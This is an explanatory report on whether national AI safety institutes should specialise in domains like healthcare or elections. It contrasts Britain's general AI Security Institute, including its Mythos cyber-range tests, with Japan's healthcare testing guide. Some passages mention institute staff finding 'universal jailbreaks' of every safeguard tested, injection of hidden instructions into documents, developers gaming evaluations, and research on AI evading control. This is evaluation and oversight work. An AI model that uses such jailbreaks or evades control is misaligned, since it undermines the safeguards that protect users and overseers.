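# Whether national AI safety institutes should specialise in domains such as healthcare, democracy and information integrity

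## What AI safety institutes do, and what it would mean for one to specialise

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without regulatory power. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Around ten governments now have one, though some have since dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. The institutes focus mainly on general-purpose models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT or Claude, which can write software, answer medical questions or draft campaign leaflets. No institute has the staff to look closely at every use of such a model, which raises the question of whether each should keep testing for every kind of risk or take responsibility for a single field, such as healthcare, elections or the accuracy of public information.

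### From Bletchley to Seoul

The idea of a national AI safety institute came from Britain. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The US government announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three together as small technical teams inside government, with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers.

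In the Bletchley Declaration, governments identified particular risks at the "frontier", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and mentioned disinformation as something frontier models might amplify. Araujo and colleagues defend that focus. They think the agencies already responsible for a sector are better judges of how AI affects it, whereas frontier models change so quickly that governments need a dedicated body to keep up.

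In May 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in an international network. It has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists the initial members as the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. India has an institute but was not an initial member, and Kenya joined although Araujo and colleagues had found no institute there a month earlier.

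The table below lists the main institutes as of late 2026. Information on the older institutes' parent bodies and initial funding comes mostly from a 2024 think tank brief, the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. The department given for Canada comes from an OECD database entry, *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026), and the French and Indian details come from Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The rows for South Korea and Australia are less certain because they rely on two web compilations, *AI Safety Institute Landscape* and Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute*.

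| Jurisdiction | Body and parent | Public money | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute; Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million at the start; £120 million more pledged in October 2026 | None |
| US | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed in 2026; standards agency NIST, Department of Commerce | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | None |
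| EU | AI Office; European Commission's digital directorate | €46.5 million to set up | Enforces the AI Act |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute; Information-technology Promotion Agency, Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Unclear | None |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre; Infocomm Media Development Authority | S$50 million to set up, in 2022 | None |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute; Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years | None |
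| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA); works with the state testing laboratory LNE | Unclear | None |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute; state research institute ETRI | Unclear | None |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute; Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | 200 million rupees earmarked | None |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute; within the federal government | A$29.9 million | None |

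The two oldest institutes differ enormously in means. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), put CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, also counted a year's share of the loan and arrived at a ratio of almost six to one. Both figures imply that Britain spends somewhere between $80 million and $90 million a year, and the extra £120 million, which AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, will widen the gap. (The US body is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most writing about it uses the older name, CAISI.)

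Only the EU AI Office can compel companies to act. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024), an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the office can request information from developers and apply sanctions. The other institutes depend on developers' consent. The US executive order of June 2026, for instance, provides for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to a model, but expressly does not authorise licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

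### Research, standards and cooperation

Araujo and colleagues sort the work of the first institutes into three functions. Research is mostly practical, experimental work on how to tell whether a model is dangerous. The UK institute, for example, has worked on "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Standards work turns such findings into guidelines that companies and other governments can follow. Some of these are voluntary, such as the US institute's 2024 draft guidance on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, while the EU's codes of practice feed directly into regulation. Cooperation means working with companies, academics and other governments, and includes the international scientific report on AI safety that 30 jurisdictions commissioned at Bletchley.

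Evaluation, the testing of models, is central to the institutes' work. Researchers devise the tests, standards writers try to set rules for how others should run them, and the results give governments something concrete to exchange. But in October 2024, Araujo and colleagues found that only the UK's institute had published substantial evaluation work, while Japan's planned to use other institutes' tests and had ruled out doing its own research and development.

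### One evaluation, from question to report

Suppose an institute wants to know whether a new model would help an inexperienced person break into a company's computer network. The example is invented, but its steps are typical.

The evaluators have to turn the question into something they can measure. They might build a practice network with known weaknesses and count an attempt as a success when the intruder reaches one protected file. They also need to decide whether to test the model, which is the trained AI itself, or the system, which is the product around it, with its instructions, tools, data and users. They would test the model with as few safeguards as possible to learn the worst a determined criminal could do, and the finished product to learn what an ordinary customer would encounter.

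How much an institute can learn from testing a model depends partly on the developer's cooperation. Variengien and Martinet stress the difference between black-box access, where testers can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, and white-box access, where they can also examine its internals. They give similar weight to whether testers see the model before or after the tuning that shapes its behaviour. If an institute can test only the finished product and it refuses to help, the evaluators learn something about the refusal but little about what the model could do without it.

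The next step is capability elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance so that evaluators do not mistake a poor result for a lack of ability. They reword their instructions, supply the software an attacker would use, and let the model try again. The result also depends on the number of attempts. A model that gets into the network on one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting in at least once over ten independent attempts. Two institutes could therefore test the same model on the same network and correctly report 10% and 65%, because one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten.

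*The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, describes four kinds of test. Automated assessments systematically put a model through many tasks. In red-teaming, experts try to provoke harmful output. Agent evaluations test models that act with some autonomy. Human uplift studies measure how much more people can do with a model than without it, for example how much it helps an inexperienced intruder.

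An uplift study might recruit 40 volunteers with no hacking experience and randomly assign half to work with the model and half with an ordinary search engine. If nine of the 20 with the model reach the file, against four of the 20 without it, the uplift is 45% minus 20%, or 25 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly minus 3 to plus 53 points, so the institute could not yet rule out that the model made no difference. It would need more volunteers, and volunteers are expensive. The method is also still unsettled. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, is taking public comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating uplift.

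Somebody also has to read the record of what the model did. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A check of the final booking can show success even when the full record of steps shows that the agent made a serious mistake. On the practice network, a model may likewise reach the file through a flaw in the test that no real company would have, or fail because a tool crashed.

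After testing a model, the institute reports its findings to the developer and to officials, and publishes some of them. Transformer reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their new models in 2026 listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found. The UK institute keeps some details of its methods private so that nobody can prepare a model for the test, and it does not certify any model as safe. Kore and Dhawan also cite a warning from researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably. A test result for one version may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

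The hacking example calls for a general-purpose evaluation, because skill at breaking into networks matters wherever people use the model. A domain evaluation tests AI for one field of use, with that field's experts, data and standards of harm. The steps are the same, but different people have to carry them out. To test whether a chatbot gives safe advice about chest pain, for example, doctors would have to write the cases and decide which wrong answers are dangerous and which are merely clumsy.

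### Four ways to specialise

People who say that institutes should specialise can mean quite different things by it.

One way for an institute to specialise is by risk area, meaning a type of danger such as cyberattack or biological misuse. Britain's institute took a step in this direction in February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. Kore and Dhawan report that it would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that bias and freedom of speech fell outside its remit. Security risks affect many parts of the economy, since the same hacking skill can be used against a hospital or a bank.

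A healthcare or elections institute would specialise by sector of use. This is rare among national institutes, though Brazil announced one for environmental applications at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to Kore and Dhawan. An institute that takes on a sector soon has to deal with its regulator, an authority with legal power over that field, such as a medicines agency or an electoral commission. Alternatively, the institute could stay general and equip the regulators. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to establish CAISI in law, described its evaluations as part of a "regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators" at a January 2026 hearing, which MeriTalk covered in *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

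An institute can also specialise by language or region. Safeguards that work in English may fail in a language the developer tested less, and countries disagree about what counts as harm. Araujo and colleagues cite a Chinese standards committee whose guidance on testing generative AI covers ethnic discrimination and leaks of trade secrets, which most governments would recognise as risks, but also incitement to overthrow the socialist system. They also suggest that smaller neighbouring countries might share a regional institute.

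The remaining kind is specialisation by function, where one body tests, another writes standards and a third awards research grants. Japan's early decision to leave research and development to others is one example. Another is the position of Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who told the same January hearing that CAISI should focus on standards because that is what NIST does well.

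The proposals do not always separate these meanings. Variengien and Martinet wrote in 2024 that countries might adopt "a division of labour based on geographical or thematic specialisations", which would streamline evaluation and let institutes develop particular areas of testing. They do not say whether "thematic" refers to risk areas or sectors. Araujo and colleagues were more specific a few months later. They imagined Japan and the Netherlands, which matter to the supply of computer chips, working on the governance of computing power. The UK and Canada, which have many researchers, would advance research, and the EU and Brazil would concentrate on regulation. Their examples do not include an institute specialising in healthcare or elections.

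By this measure, no institute is fully general. Every institute in the table except the EU AI Office leaves enforcement to other bodies, which is already specialisation by function, and many have narrowed their work further. India chose to work on standards and identifying risks rather than regulation. In slides for an advisory committee, NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI, including the spread of American AI through the economy, strategic competition with China and the protection of US models from adversaries. Canada's institute funds projects on AI in the legal system and on equality between languages, according to *AI Safety Institute Landscape*. Governments disagree about which kind of specialisation to choose and how much other work to give up for it.

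### Expertise, economic priorities and fragmentation

The case for giving each institute a domain starts with duplicated work. Araujo and colleagues observed in 2024 that each institute was mainly doing general evaluations with little connection to its own country, and they expected diminishing returns as more joined in. Critics of the early institutes added that testing a model in isolation cannot show how it will behave in every setting where people use it. An institute that works with nurses or election officials might notice failures that a general test would miss, though how often this happens is an empirical question. Existing sector agencies might notice them just as well with some technical help, which Araujo and colleagues think a general institute can provide by supplying expertise while other agencies train their own staff.

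Governments also have reasons other than safety for choosing domains. Most of the institutes sit under ministries responsible for industry, technology or commerce, which have other goals. The Centre for Future Generations noted that the EU AI Office and Singapore's centre have to balance safety against innovation and the adoption of AI. Transformer makes a similar point about the US Department of Commerce, whose main job is to promote economic growth. Araujo and colleagues foresaw a second wave of institutes more interested in the benefits of AI, which might appeal to developing countries, and cited discussions in India about health, education and agriculture. A ministry might pick healthcare because faulty AI could hurt patients, or because it wants hospitals to buy AI sooner. The two programmes could look much alike on paper, and would probably differ only when a test produced an unfavourable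 result.

Another problem is fragmentation. Institutes may test different things in incompatible ways, so that nobody can compare or reuse the results and some risks go untested. As the arithmetic of repeated attempts shows, this can easily happen even when two institutes ask the same question. Dividing the work also requires trust, because a country that stops testing in some field has to rely on whoever still does, through changes of government and cuts in funding. In June 2026 the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Any partner that had left a field to the Americans would have had no public results to use. Araujo and colleagues also ask how information about models would flow between an institute that only does research and one inside a regulator, or between countries with trade barriers against each other. Overlap uses money and scarce staff, but they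 count it as an extra line of defence.

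## The United Kingdom: one institute testing frontier models for every sector

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* (2026). It has narrowed its work to security risks but has never taken charge of a sector such as health or finance.

### A mission to avoid surprises

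The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published in November 2023, states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances ...". Unlike a medicines agency, which judges products after companies submit them, the institute had to find out what AI could do before the rest of government encountered it, so it asked developers for access to their models before release.

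According to the AI Security Institute's timeline, it had begun this pre-release testing by February 2024. That May it published its first technical results, which covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology, the abilities of AI agents and the strength of safeguards. In November and December it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its American counterpart.

The AI Security Institute now also studies alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as intended), control (how to supervise those that do not) and human influence, including AI persuasion. Its work on "societal resilience", or how society can cope as critical sectors adopt AI, comes closest to sector work. In April 2025 the institute announced 20 grants for outside projects on systemic safety.

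The AI Security Institute's main public results still concern models. According to its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, models in 2023 could handle only apprentice-level hacking tasks, which require less than a year's experience. By 2025 they were starting to complete tasks that typically require ten years or more. Over about the same period, success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40%.

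### The new name and the end of work on bias

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Kyle's department stated in that day's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

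Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Others saw the change as a retreat. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute described a pivot from safety to national security. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

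Hogarth had a point about the tests, because the results from May 2024, nine months before the renaming, already dealt with weapons, hacking and safeguards. The institute gave up little that it was visibly testing, but it lost room to expand. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the original mandate as broad, which would have let the institute take up bias when it had the staff. After February 2025, a researcher who wanted to know whether a frontier model ranks job applicants differently by ethnic origin would have had to argue against the government's published position.

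Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias and freedom of speech. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is about adopting AI responsibly across the economy. As Kyle described them, neither involves testing a frontier model for bias before its release, and nobody seems to have been given that job.

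The letter also uses "security" to cover more than threats from criminals. Kyle told the institute to test models, open or closed, wherever they came from, and warned that some risks might come from the models themselves.

### Money, staff and the Mythos test

The institute has grown from just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 to more than 100 now. It has a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million, a little under two years' worth of that budget. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the institute will use the money to test new AI systems and develop technical standards.

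The same package funded several more specialised ventures. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the trade body techUK, counts more than £415 million for AI security in the package, so roughly £295 million went elsewhere, including to an AI Biosecurity Lab. The government has kept its general institute and is building specialist bodies around it, each focused on an area of risk.

The AI Security Institute's best-known evaluation concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and considered too powerful for general release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports two kinds of test, one of which was a set of "capture the flag" exercises, where a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

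The other was a pair of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising a whole attack. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the evaluators estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos did not finish "Cooling Tower", a range about industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office IT that came before the industrial part, so the evaluators warned against concluding that it was bad at industrial attacks.

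The successes came on ranges with no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The evaluators concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

### The argument for a general institute

Nobody tested Mythos for hospitals or banks in particular, and a supporter of the British model would say that nobody needed to. The case goes roughly like this:

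1. Companies in every sector build their products on the same few models.
2. A dangerous capability or a weak safeguard in one of those models therefore carries over to all the products built on it, and one good test can serve everybody.
3. Few people can run such tests well, and developers will show an unreleased model to only a handful of outsiders.
4. Agencies that understand medicine, finance and broadcasting already exist, and they can handle whatever is peculiar to their field.

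If all of this holds, a country should put its best testers in one place and point them at the models.

The claim about shared models is true of chatbots and much new software, but plenty of AI in use isn't built on frontier models. According to the Treasury's announcement, AI helps clinicians in the National Health Service analyse more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month, about a third of the total. Software that reads scans is typically a specialised image-recognition system. If the NHS software is too, the institute could test every frontier model and learn nothing about it.

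### Whether a result for the model holds for the product

The claim that results carry over between sectors is strongest for deliberate misuse. A criminal attacking a network will use whichever route to the model has the fewest safeguards, so it hardly matters what else companies have built on it. The Mythos result was therefore useful to any organisation with a network. In May 2026 the FCA, which regulates financial firms, joined the Bank of England and the Treasury in warning that frontier models could already hack better, faster and more cheaply than a skilled practitioner. They told firms to make sure their boards understood the risk and to fix weaknesses faster. MLex's *UK financial services firms warned of frontier AI cyber risks* (2026) linked the warning to British tests of frontier models.

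Reassuring results carry over much less well, partly because they go out of date. A month after the first Mythos evaluation, the institute tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, since with ten attempts each, two equally able models would show a gap that large about 37% of the time by chance (Fisher's exact test). The Cooling Tower result matters more, because an official who had taken the April failure on that test as reassurance for, say, water companies would have been wrong within weeks.

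The size of the budget also affects the result. The evaluators let Mythos process up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, per attempt. Its performance was still improving at that limit, and they expected it to improve further beyond it. A failure therefore shows only that the model could not complete the task within the budget it was given.

Safeguards raise a different difficulty. The institute found a way round the protections of every system it tested, although their strength varied widely, as Computer Weekly reported in its coverage of the Trends Report. Staff needed only minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safety rules, in an earlier model, and several hours in a later one. The result of a safeguard test is therefore closer to a measure of the expert hours needed to get past the protections than to a pass or a fail.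 A company that adds its own filters to the model may increase that time for its product, and one that alters the model may reduce it.

Suppose, though, that a model passes and nobody changes it afterwards. If evaluators hold 300 test conversations with it and see no dangerous answer, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1% (three divided by the number of conversations). A product that handles 10,000 conversations a day could still give up to 100 dangerous answers daily without contradicting the test. This calculation also assumes that the test conversations resembled real ones, which is doubtful if the testers asked about pathogens and the customers ask about chest pain.

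So a serious failure at model level matters to every sector, but a pass gives a hospital little information about the product it is considering. The institute accepts at least part of this argument, since it does not certify any model as safe.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's objection

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published a few days before the Seoul summit, gave the fullest critique of testing models in isolation. The institute's researchers spoke to dozens of people who work on evaluations and to experts on safety in fields such as pharmaceuticals. They argued that developers can game the tests, by training a model on the questions or by choosing which tests to use, and that existing methods are especially poor at detecting harm to minority communities. They also worried about a "bait-and-switch", in which the UK's AI safety institute examines one version of a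 model while the public gets another.

Their most fundamental objection is that safety is not a property of a model. People who test a drug or an aircraft engine know fairly well how it will be used, but nobody knows that about a general-purpose model. The harm a model does also depends on its surroundings, including how it changes the behaviour of the people who work with it.

In an invented example, an AI tool drafts hospital letters and makes an error in ten out of every hundred. The staff distrust it, check everything and catch 95% of the errors, so one letter in 200 reaches a patient with a mistake. A better tool makes an error in only two out of every hundred, but the staff come to rely on it and catch only half, so one letter in 100 reaches a patient with a mistake. A test of the two models would correctly show that the second is more accurate, but the hospital would be safer with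 the first.

*Safety first?* recommends that the institute work with "empowered and resourced" sector regulators on ways to test whether products are safe and work as intended in particular settings. It does not propose that the institute pick a sector. It suggests starting with AI tools that the government was piloting itself, and including systems well behind the frontier. It also calls for Parliament to give the institute and the regulators power to demand access to models and training data, and to block releases. The paper compares the arrangement without such powers to testing a new drug to standards set only by its manufacturer.

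Their evidence was interviews and comparisons with other industries. They did not count how often a product had failed after its underlying model had done well, so they showed that context can matter but not how often it does. Still, the reply that the institute could simply extrapolate from its own tests looks weak even in cybersecurity, its best subject. A bank wants to know whether Mythos could break into a well-defended network like its own, and the April evaluation could not show this. The evaluators planned to build cyber ranges with active defenders, which amounts to adding context.

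### Scarce staff and uncertain access

The scarcity of technical staff is a better reason for keeping the institute general. Developers told the think tank ICFG that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, though ICFG called this anecdotal (*The AI Safety Institute Network*, 2024). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warns against overstretching them. A hundred specialists divided evenly among ten sectors would make ten teams of ten, none of which could do what the Mythos evaluators did.

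People who know how to test frontier models are scarce. Testing a medical product also takes doctors, but the health service employs plenty of them. The general institute can help by sharing its tools, without using much staff time. Inspect, its software for running evaluations, is free to all, and several other national institutes already use it. Sector regulators could use it too.

Access to models before release depends on developers' consent and has proved unreliable. By May 2024, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access the British institute requested. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the second time in a month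 that Anthropic had not submitted a model. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the reversal in October, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. A British minister then confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models (WAM, 2026).

Ten sector institutes would have had even less leverage over the White House in this episode than one famous institute. But a country that relies on one body's early access to models has few alternatives when another government blocks that access. A regulator with legal power over banks or medical devices can at least demand evidence about a product that a company wants to sell in its market, whoever made the model inside.

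### Whether the sector regulators are ready

The government has long counted on those regulators. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation government response* (2024), ministers described their framework as building on an "expert regulatory ecosystem" and announced more than £100 million for both AI innovation and regulators' technical skills. For comparison, the Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that running an established safety regulator typically costs more than £100 million a year.

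The law firm Bird & Bird's survey *AI regulation in the UK* describes joint work on AI agents by the authorities for competition, communications, data protection and finance. Other regulators have been slower to take account of AI. The argument for a general institute depends on regulators being competent in practice, because every risk the institute leaves out falls to them. Where they are slow, a focused institute leaves a gap, and its general tests cannot show how large that gap is.

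### Focus, speed and published priorities

Responding to the Ada Lovelace Institute's critique, Araujo and colleagues accept that the first institutes left out parts of AI safety, but regard this as a drawback of a deliberate choice to focus. Focus gave the institutes a problem that warranted government action, questions that scientists could tackle, and a mission that companies and other countries could share. They propose that each institute publish its priorities in order, explain why it is taking some subjects first, and state its intention to reach others later.

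Britain has done about half of this. The institute published a research agenda in May 2025, and Kyle wrote in his letter that security came first because the capabilities most relevant to national security had been rising for 18 months. But he dropped bias altogether instead of scheduling it for later.

They also worry that an institute may duplicate the work of standards bodies and other organisations that already have expertise and legitimacy, which divides responsibility among too many bodies and adds bureaucracy. But the older international organisations are often slow, and working through them may slow the institutes too. The same trade-off applies within the UK. The institute published its Mythos results within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, which would have been unlikely if a dozen regulators had first had to agree on the tests.

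The risk of duplication inside Britain has grown since 2024. The October 2026 Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The institute already studies how AI systems evade control. Overlap adds protection when two bodies check the same danger independently, but less when they compete for the same few experts.

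Another argument for keeping the institute away from regulation is that companies cooperate more readily with a body that cannot punish them. Araujo and colleagues make this argument, but they also see a danger that officials grow too close to the firms they test. The government's agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, announced in the same press release as the institute's new name, illustrates the danger. A different unit negotiated the agreement, but the government was now a prospective customer of a company whose models its institute tests.

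### Links with regulators since 2024

The institute has built its closest ties with security agencies, such as the National Cyber Security Centre. It has fewer reported links with sector regulators, and even in finance, where these are most developed, the connection is loose. The May 2026 warning to financial firms does not mention the institute by name. In July the Bank of England started a forum where large banks share experience of using frontier AI for cyber defence. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* lists the FCA, the Treasury and the cyber security centre as the official participants.

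Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set requirements for British firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms that meet them. This would let the institute influence testing in many sectors without doing the tests itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concede that the proposal goes beyond the institute's current remit and would take a deliberate political decision.

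In November 2026 a committee of MPs called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could demand independent checks of developers' safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable and the institute to supply the technical evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for the same kind of legal powers, but wanted them shared between the AI Security Institute and the sector regulators. Under the committee's plan, the AI Security Institute would go on testing models for everyone, and the new regulator would presumably become the main user of its results.

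## Japan: a healthcare testing guide written inside a general institute

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) covers AI in general but, unlike the British institute, has also set up groups for particular sectors. In March 2025 it created a Business Demonstration Working Group, in which companies work out how to evaluate the safety of AI in real products. In April 2026 its healthcare subgroup published a guide to testing medical chatbots and similar tools.

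### Two groups for sectors and two for shared problems

The working group answers to the institute's steering committee, and private companies do most of its work, according to Japan AISI's slides *事業実証WGの取組について* (2025). Two of the working group's four sub-groups cover specific sectors (healthcare and robotics). The other two cover data quality and conformity assessment, which means checking that a product meets a stated standard.

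The group's vision paper, Japan AISI's *Business Demonstration Project to Promote AI Utilization through AI Safety Evaluation* (2025), explains how the four should work together. The sector groups start from real products and develop test scenarios, data and tools. The cross-sector groups turn what these have in common into general methods, which the sector groups then apply. This could help with shared problems such as outdated information. A hospital chatbot that looks up treatment guidelines and a bank chatbot that looks up loan terms will both give wrong answers if nobody removes old documents. Data quality standards already exist, but most were written for structured company databases, and many firms do not know which one to follow.

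The group chose healthcare and robotics because Japan is strong in both, safety is especially important in them, and other countries are interested in them. It expects to add more sectors later.

Japan has less reason than Britain to worry about spreading scarce specialists too thinly, because its institute borrows them from companies. Apart from taking part in the international network's joint tests, the institute mostly produces guidance, so a healthcare group takes few people away from other work. But companies test their own products, and the institute takes no part in checking the results.

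### Safety as a way to get AI adopted

The vision paper's main argument is economic. Japan is short of workers, and AI could do some of the work, but many organisations hesitate to use it because nobody has told them how much safety is enough. Hospitals are one example. In one survey, 59.8% of doctors named clerical work as a cause of their overtime, second only to patient care. AI could draft doctors' discharge summaries, but hospitals have no agreed way to tell whether such a tool is good enough.

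The working group hopes that clear evaluation methods will remove this hesitation. It calls this approach "offensive safety", in contrast to "defensive" measures that only reduce risk. It also expects such methods to cut the cost of excessive precautions and make Japanese industry more competitive. The government's AI Basic Plan of December 2025 similarly treats combining innovation with safety as the AI industry's "winning path", according to seminar slides by the Japan Digital Health Alliance, a trade association (JaDHA, 2026; approximate translation).

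The Japanese programme therefore openly aims both to protect patients and to get hospitals to buy AI sooner. These aims agree as long as safety doubts are what keep hospitals from buying, but they conflict when a stricter test would delay a product that hospitals already want. The vision paper has no rule for that case.

### Ten perspectives, applied to medicine

Japan AISI's general guide of September 2024 lists ten "evaluation perspectives", or aspects of safety that a tester should look at. The institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* (2026) explains that these were based on American, British and Singaporean documents and on six of the ten principles in the Japanese government's AI guidelines for business, chosen because they matter most for safety. The healthcare group kept all ten perspectives and worked out what each means in medicine.

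| Perspective | What the healthcare group added | A question a tester might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | Unproven treatments, emotional dependence, advice that puts people off seeing a doctor | Does a message about suicide lead to a helpline? |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Invented drug interactions, false reassurance about urgent symptoms | Does the product admit when it cannot answer? |
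| Fairness and inclusion | Worse answers for women, older people or patients with rare diseases | Is accuracy similar across groups? |
| High-risk and unintended use | People using an unapproved product for diagnosis | Does it refuse to give a definite diagnosis? |
| Privacy | Medical histories, genetic data, patients recognisable by a rare disease | Can a user extract another patient's data? |
| Security | Attacks that change health advice or steal records | Can an instruction hidden in a document change the answer? |
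| Explainability | Sources for doses and warnings | Do the cited papers exist? |
| Robustness | Dialect, abbreviations, brand and generic drug names | Do two wordings of a question get the same answer? |
| Data quality | Outdated medical guidelines in the product's database | Who removes old guidance, and when? |
| Verifiability | Records that help explain how a patient came to harm | Can the company reproduce an answer it gave? |

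The group attached real cases to each perspective. In 2023 an American eating disorder charity had to withdraw a chatbot called Tessa, which had recommended calorie restrictions to people it was meant to help. In 2024 a World Health Organization chatbot told a user that the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab was still in clinical trials, although it had won US approval the year before. A general test of truthfulness would be unlikely to include a question about the drug's approval.

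Not everything in the guide is specific to medicine, however. Two of its six red-teaming examples are clearly medical. In one, a user reports chest pain or faintness, and in the other, a user tells the product to answer as a doctor. The other four would suit almost any chatbot. They check whether it refuses to explain how to make a bomb, refers suicidal users to support, keeps its instructions secret and protects other people's data. Medical knowledge comes in mainly through the doctors who write the test cases and judge the answers, and through the language used in testing. Most leading medical models learned from English data, so the group advises testing with Japanese dialects, plain language and the words that older people use.

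The guide's most direct evidence that general tests miss things comes from SherLOCK, a company in the healthcare group that offers AI testing. SherLOCK reports that models which had passed general safety tests could still give advice unsuited to Japanese clinical guidelines, and that in tests for one disease context it found a recommendation that users diagnose themselves. It does not name the models or give failure rates, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Trials of medical chatbots with patients and doctors provide much firmer evidence on this point.

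### Five phases and about 150 questions

The healthcare guide also sets out when to test and who should do it. It covers the whole product, including the database behind it, the screen users see and the terms of use. A guide for products is one practical answer to the Ada Lovelace Institute's earlier objection that safety is not a property of a model.

The group divides a product's life into five phases. During design, the company decides who will use the product and what the AI must not do, rates each risk by impact and likelihood, and checks which laws apply. It then selects a model, considering contracts and server location as well as medical exam scores. Some services must keep medical information in Japan, so a company may have to reject a high-scoring model because its provider stores data abroad.

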